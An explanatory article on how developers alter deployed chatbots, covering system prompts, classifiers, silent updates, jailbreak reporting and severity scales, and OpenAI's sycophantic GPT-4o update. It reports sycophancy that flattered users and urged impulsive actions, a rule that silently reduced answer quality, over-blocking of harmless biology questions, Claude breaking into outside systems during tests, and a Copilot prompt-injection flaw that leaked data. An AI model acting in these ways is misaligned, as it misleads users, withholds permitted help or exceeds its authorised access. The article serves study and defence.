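# How AI developers change chatbots after release: fixes, restrictions and new personalities

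## The parts of a deployed chatbot that can be changed after release

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. Such a model is essentially a very long list of learned numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. For most chatbots, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the chatbot over the internet. The developer can therefore change the chatbot at any time for all users at once, without asking them and often without telling them. Developers do this to block newly found misuse, add limits and warnings, and alter how the chatbot talks.

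A chatbot of 2026 consists of several parts, and its developer can replace most of them separately while the service keeps running. Microsoft had fewer options in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated the language of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours of its release on March 23, users were feeding it slogans and getting it to repeat whatever they typed, and Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted tweets, but this didn't prevent new ones. Its only quick remedy was to take the bot offline, which it did about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets after launch.

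### One message, from the app to the answer

Suppose somebody opens the Claude app, selects the model Claude Fable 5 and asks what a high potassium reading in a blood test means.

The message starts in the app. Here the developer controls the menus, the usage limits and the default settings, including how long a model reasons before it answers. A new default can take effect at once, and the model's name gives no hint of it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. The models were called Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the whole time. (Anthropic did explain the change in a dialog box inside the product.)

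Before a user's question reaches the model, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes a text that opens every conversation in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps, supplies current facts and encourages certain behavior. Anthropic revises it from time to time. Since the prompt is only text, editing it is probably the fastest way to change how a model behaves. OpenAI's response to an update that made GPT-4o fawning in April 2025 allows a rough comparison. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

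The next part is a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and blocks those it judges harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models run on every request and cover everything the model is about to read, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The classifier might well have blocked the potassium question in Fable 5's first weeks, because Anthropic released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 the company switched to a classifier that blocks far fewer everyday health questions, without changing the model's name. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier.

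When the classifier flags a biology question, the system usually falls back to a less capable model, here Claude Opus 5, which answers the request instead. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Fallback is one way of choosing which model answers, a choice many services leave to an automatic router. A developer can rewrite the routing rules without changing the models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change on October 3, 2025. ChatGPT's router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. It then began sending these conversations to a retrained GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model.

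A chatbot can thus handle a message differently than the model name the user picked would suggest, and developers have not always made this visible. Fable's original safeguards included a rule to "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user when a request was about building frontier language models. Anthropic had disclosed the rule in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" in June 2026, after which Anthropic apologized and made these requests fall back visibly as well.

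The chosen model then takes in the system prompt and the question and uses its weights to produce an answer piece by piece. To change the weights, the developer has to train them further and test the result, so this is the slowest layer to change, though going back to an old version is quicker. New weights often get a new name, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year without renaming it. The software that runs the weights can change too. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for September 25, 2026 describes a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled pictures. OpenAI fixed it, kept both names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

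Classifiers can also check an answer while the model is writing it and stop the answer partway. The developer can retrain these classifiers about as often as the input checks, again without giving the model a new name.

### Post-training

Developers make a model's weights in two stages. A very large training run on text produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the company trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. To update GPT-4o, the company did new post-training, often testing many small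 adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate. Because the same weights produce every answer, a change meant for one kind of conversation can affect others.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Other companies build products on these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request must name a model, using either a snapshot name or an alias.

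A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a December 2025 snapshot. Programs that used the alias then got a different model, while those that used the old snapshot's dated name kept the old one. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes a Gemini alias that always points to the latest stable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

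The form of a name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls this confusion a common misconception and promises that the company does not update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing identifier. "Configuration" evidently excludes the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities), since Anthropic says these can all change and that users occasionally notice small differences as a result. Pinning a snapshot therefore fixes the model's weights but not the rest of the system.

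Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users experience and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and a date. An unannounced new safety classifier would count, even if the weights stayed the same. An update can keep the old model name without being silent. Anthropic released its new biology classifier under the old name, but gave a date and a public explanation. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came much closer to being silent. OpenAI later conceded that it had not proactively announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little about what had changed.

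### Why the app and the API can differ

A request through the API bypasses many of the parts that a developer can change in its chatbot app. Anthropic's revisions to its apps' system prompt do not apply to the API. When a request is blocked, the Claude apps switch to another model by default, but the API stops the request unless the customer has set up a fallback. Three faulty changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, and Anthropic found that none of them had affected the API. Models can also be retired from the app and the API on different dates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but made no change to the API at the time.

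Developers sometimes seem to use one name for two sets of weights. 9to5Mac reported that in August 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, with more direct answers and tighter formatting. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), this version was only for ChatGPT's chat mode. The same week, OpenAI pointed an API alias, chat-latest, to the newest ChatGPT model. It offered the alias for trying out chat improvements and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for production use. That advice only makes sense if the two were different models, even though ChatGPT's users also knew theirs as GPT-5.6 Sol.

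Third-party hosts add further variation. Microsoft's Azure sells access to OpenAI's models with a content filter that is on by default and that OpenAI's own API lacks. Someone who tests a model through an API or a third-party host may therefore be testing something that the app's users never encounter. This is hard to check because none of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey with both an app and an API disclose which dated snapshot runs the app.

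### Sorting updates by purpose and by layer

An update can fix a fault, such as a vulnerability to a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). It can also add a restriction or a warning, or change the chatbot's persona, the consistent tone and manner that users encounter. A developer can pursue any of these aims by changing the model's weights, the system around them (prompt, classifiers, router, serving software) or the product that users see.

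| Purpose | Weights | Surrounding system | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a vulnerability or other fault | OpenAI rolled back a days-old o4-mini snapshot after its monitoring tools detected more content flags (June 2025) | Anthropic retrained a biology classifier that had blocked many harmless requests (August 2026) | Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning (April 2026) |
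| Adding a restriction or warning | OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress and point people to crisis services (October 2025) | Anthropic set classifiers to move flagged Fable requests to an Opus model (2026) | Anthropic added a notice to its apps for conversations that switch models (2026) |
| Changing a persona | OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness (May 2024 to April 2025) | OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make it more conversational (January 2026) | OpenAI gave users a menu for tone, warmth and emoji (in place by January 2026) |

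Some updates change more than one part of a chatbot. Anthropic wanted its wordy Opus 4.7 model to write less, and worked on that through training, prompting and product design together. One line in the system prompt reduced code quality, and the company withdrew it after four days. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which part a company changed. In its February 10, 2026 note on GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI promised a more measured tone but did not explain how it made the change. The matching API alias moved to a new model the same day, which suggests new weights.

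The part that developers change also determines which products a fix affects. A new system prompt for an app affects only that app, and a new classifier protects only the services that run it. New model weights affect every product built on them.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Developers have little control over these open-weight models after release, because their prompts, classifiers and router do not come with the weights. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that want the safeguards of OpenAI's hosted services may have to build their own.

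According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit request rates, cut off accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers that a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on other servers and private disks survive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could reverse the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month.

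Protection therefore has to be built into the weights before release. One approach is to filter harmful topics out of the text used for the first training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, but it describes the available techniques as immature overall.

Because a developer cannot repair open-weight models that users have downloaded, those users are also protected from unwanted changes. The weights on an organization's own machines will be the same next year, with no surprise change of persona and no retirement date. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) accepts that an organization can go on using a version it holds and improve it through further training. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open release for the most capable systems, counts private local use, adaptation to neglected languages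 and independent auditing among the real benefits.

This control has limits. The original developer may stop publishing new versions or attach a stricter license, and nobody can rebuild the model from different data with the weights alone, so *Project Greenhouse* warns of a "dead end" for organizations that depend on other people's releases. The stability also applies only to those who run the copy themselves. Many customers instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Abraham and Bucknall found that one such company, Groq, automatically moves requests for older versions of Meta's Llama models to newer ones, which turns the older version names into aliases.

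## How faults are found, reported and ranked

The developer of a hosted chatbot can often change it within hours, but someone first has to notice a fault. Developers learn of faults from users, automated monitoring, people who deliberately attack the system, journalists and governments.

### Where reports come from

Users report faults by rating answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, writing to customer support and complaining on social media. These reports work well for catching updates that make a product visibly worse, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. They are much less useful for catching misuse, because people who get a chatbot to help with a crime have no reason to complain. Users also seldom object to answers that are pleasant but wrong. Rating buttons give developers little information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.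 Here’s How to Fix It*, tried the rating button in Google's chatbot. They could label a response unsafe but couldn't describe the method that had produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report.

Automated monitoring covers conversations that nobody complains about. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.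 It also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But these figures come from a comparison with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. A 1% rate would also mean 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations, too many for people to read without some ranking.

Monitoring is harder when the developer doesn't keep the conversations. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it can miss misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November the company began a public test of a tool that looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

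An automated search can also miss faults if it doesn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. But it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found only while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four cases came from tests rather than users' chats, but a monitor of users' chats could also miss transcripts.

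Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Developers do it themselves and also invite outsiders, some from governments. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (who runs FAR.AI) wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Whether an attack fails therefore depends on the attackers' methods and budget as well as on the model. Red teams also tend to look for harms that show up within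 a single test, so they can easily miss a habit that hurts people over months of use.

Journalists usually hear of a fault after it has affected someone, and they pick the cases that make a story. But they can get a very quick response. On February 16, 2023, the *New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. The next day, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Governments can compel a response, as the United States did in June 2026 after it learned of a report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They focus mostly on national security, so they may take a long time to look at a chatbot that gives poor medical advice.

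### Software flaws and behavioral weaknesses

How a developer can respond to a report depends on the kind of fault. A software flaw usually has a definite fix. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could pass private data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, the standard public list of software flaws. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

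The repair closed one route for stealing data but did not cure the underlying weakness, which is that a language model receives instructions and documents as the same kind of text and sometimes follows instructions that appear in a document. Developers can make such failures and jailbreaks rarer, but they can seldom eliminate them. Even after a developer trains a model or a classifier against a known jailbreak technique, a reworded version may still work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 paper by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, who proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't give attackers a way to find a prompt that works, so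 developers can still make the search slow and expensive.

Companies disagree with outside researchers about how hard it is to fix individual jailbreaks. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer could block one class quickly and still be vulnerable to others. But even a partial fix is worth having when people are already using the technique, which is a reason to accept jailbreak reports.

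### The case for outside reporting, and what companies have adopted

People outside a company find many faults that its own staff miss, but reporting them can be risky. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observed that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. In response, some researchers chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends.

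The paper proposes that companies give researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts. Because criminals could pose as researchers, the paper suggests letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

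*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) discusses how third parties report AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and most asked for the model's name but not its version or whether the reporter had used the app or the API. A model can change a lot while keeping the same name, and developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a problem. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to file five reports.

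Companies have adopted some of this since, mostly for cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted, then sign a nondisclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings by criteria they can't see. There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until the company has fixed it, but Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even fixed ones without the company's consent.

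Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and send it to other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs or have no such program. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

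Legal protection for people who test models seems to have improved least. Probing a model for harmful answers still violates developers' usage policies, and a company's safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security program.

Efforts to share reports have made more progress. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a public demo of FLARE-AI, a form with six required fields. It prepares one report for several developers, security bodies and incident databases, though only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly when it launched in July. One option is to send the report to CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Its staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue a CVE number.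 That process suits a flaw like the one in Copilot, but it is less clear when anyone could mark a jailbreak as fixed.

### The menu of responses

A developer that has confirmed a serious fault can do several things short of switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out five groups of measures for potentially catastrophic risks in models whose developers still control access:

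- **Restricting users:** block particular people or groups, or keep the model available only to an approved list.
- **Limiting frequency:** cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- **Restricting capabilities or features:** filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, reset long conversations, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model.
- **Restricting uses:** forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
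- **Shutting down:** take the model off the market, disconnect its power or, at the extreme, destroy it.

Developers can combine these measures. Filtering suits a model that might reveal a dangerous biological design, because a single answer can cause harm. Frequency limits suit harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. Shutdown becomes more disruptive as more businesses rely on a model. Few relied on Tay when Microsoft withdrew it, or on Galactica, a science model that made things up, when Meta withdrew it after three days.

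Most of the available responses only work if the developer has prepared for them. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to work out in advance which threats they face and what evidence would trigger a response. In one of their examples, the trigger is proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. To do this, the company needs a list of those customers, an older model ready to take the traffic and contracts that permit the switch.

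The company must also settle who can make the decision. An output filter has to act automatically because a person would respond too late, but an unfamiliar problem requires human judgment. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Toyota lets any production worker stop the line.

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone after a US order required it to exclude foreign nationals. The order was written as a restriction on users, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

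### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

Developers can't treat every report as an emergency, and the number of reports is growing. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), participants described how AI-assisted discovery was adding to the work of checking and repairing software flaws, and stressed that more flaws don't automatically mean more risk. Software security has long had a common scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when Anthropic proposed four criteria on June 30, 2026, in a draft begun with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

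- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In a fuller draft from July, Anthropic adds the four scores to place a jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring.

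Two hypothetical reports show how this affects urgency. In the first, a prompt spreading on social media gets a chatbot to find an old, well-known flaw in a program. In the second, a researcher confidentially reports a technique that took months of specialist work to discover. The technique gets the model to write expert-level attacks on many kinds of software, but only after skilled prompting and many retries.

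| Criterion | Viral prompt | Confidential technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free scanners find the same flaw | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Low |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, but below the maximum score |

The viral prompt can wait, though it may be embarrassing, but the confidential technique needs work now, while few people know about it. If somebody posts the technique online, its discoverability score rises to the maximum and its total score increases, even though the model hasn't changed. If attackers then use it to cause devastating damage to power grids, it falls into the most severe class. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for this class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The company is also setting up a team to monitor the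 main reporting channels around the clock.

Scores can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At the time, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Because the scores are added, a dangerous technique gets a lower total while it is secret, even though someone else could discover it at any time. The July draft partly corrects for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which reviewers may raise, for instance when no fix is likely soon.

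Resilient Cyber calls the criteria a solid foundation but objects that they ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter draws on the history of CVSS, which measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced that approach with one that considers more of the circumstances. Anthropic's last two criteria address how easily an attack could happen, but a developer would still need to know which systems its customers have connected to the model.

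There is also the question of who does the grading. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand attack, so they have a reason to score jailbreaks low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and they want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Resilient Cyber would hand the work to an independent body, preferably the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.)

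In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The Forum's scale could reach more developers than Anthropic's first draft did, but companies would still be writing the scale used to grade jailbreaks of their own models.

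## Retraining the model, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can try to block a faulty model's bad answers from outside the model, or retrain the model to give them less often. Developers also retrain released models to make routine improvements, which sometimes introduces new faults. The best-documented example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered people.

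### How training scores an answer

To retrain a model, a developer repeats post-training, with new example answers for the fine-tuning stage or new reward signals for the reinforcement learning stage. In reinforcement learning, an answer's score usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the simplest case, the total reward R is a weighted sum:

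R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the answer's score on one signal, and each w is the importance the developer chooses to give that signal. (The w's are separate from the weights inside the model.) OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o contain no formula or numbers, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The main signal measures quality, and a second signal predicts whether the user will approve.

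| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The answers and their scores on each signal stay the same, but the flattering answer wins once user approval makes up more than a third of the total. A developer could raise that share from 0.2 to 0.3 without changing the winner, then reverse the result with another small increase.

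How far the model's behavior shifts also depends on how hard training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βR)

Here β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the flattering one scores 0.1 higher, as it does with equal weights. The trained model then flatters about 73% of the time with β at 10, and about 95% of the time with β at 30. But this kind of training amplifies what the model already tends to do, so if the original model flattered only 1% of the time, a β of 10 would raise that to less than 3%.

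Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βR) across the original model's answers, where R is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. The average reward determines the outcome only when that pressure is weak. When it is strong, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can make the model agree more often, even if candid answers score better on average.

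### The update and its withdrawal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI published a short explanation of its sycophantic update on April 29, 2025, and a longer one on May 2. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

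Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose the version it released. Engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which gave some users a new version and compared their behavior with that of other users. People preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

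The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the fault before launch and released the update anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI let the favorable numbers outweigh the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call."

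OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could pass.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap until the rollback, which took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

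OpenAI said the restored version gave "more balanced" responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version, HH, but left users with one that was still sycophantic. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for the disturbing conversations that users had begun reporting by March and that continued through the summer.

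### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. In the longer post it promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch;
- block launches over personality and other behavioral problems, even when the numbers look good;
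- rely more on hand testing;
- in some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is good evidence that the company began testing for sycophancy. It reports results from prompts that resemble real conversations and could draw a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. That is a sensible repair, but a model can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic. The A/B sample is somewhat stronger evidence than the prompt scores because it came from real conversations rather than a fixed set of prompts.

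The company also became more open about small changes. In April, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman had announced the GPT-4o update on X as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality," and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little. A later announcement, quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier." OpenAI called the changes subtle and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the quoted announcement gives no test results and mentions no limitations. OpenAI did not publish evaluations of its October 3 update for users in distress until 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). They compared the new version with the August 15 version and included new tests for emotional reliance.

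Users did get a choice of personalities, including "candid," "quirky" and "friendly." The promises about internal decisions are harder to check, because users never see a bad model that the company holds back, and outsiders don't know how much influence the people who test models by hand have. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases," so it could skip the phase for a particular update without breaking its word.

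The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had looked very good on measures that included daily return visits.

### Testing OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part." It didn't publish an experiment that tested each change separately. The rollback doesn't show which changes were responsible, because it reversed them all at once. To separate the effects of just the three changes it named, OpenAI would need to compare eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination of those changes, including none.

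The two posts also differ on what was new. In the first, OpenAI says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while in the second it describes an additional reward signal based on them. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. The ratings may previously have been used in training in some other way. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler account, saying OpenAI had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

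A controlled experiment at Meta makes this plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to predicted "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to an answer. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

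| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

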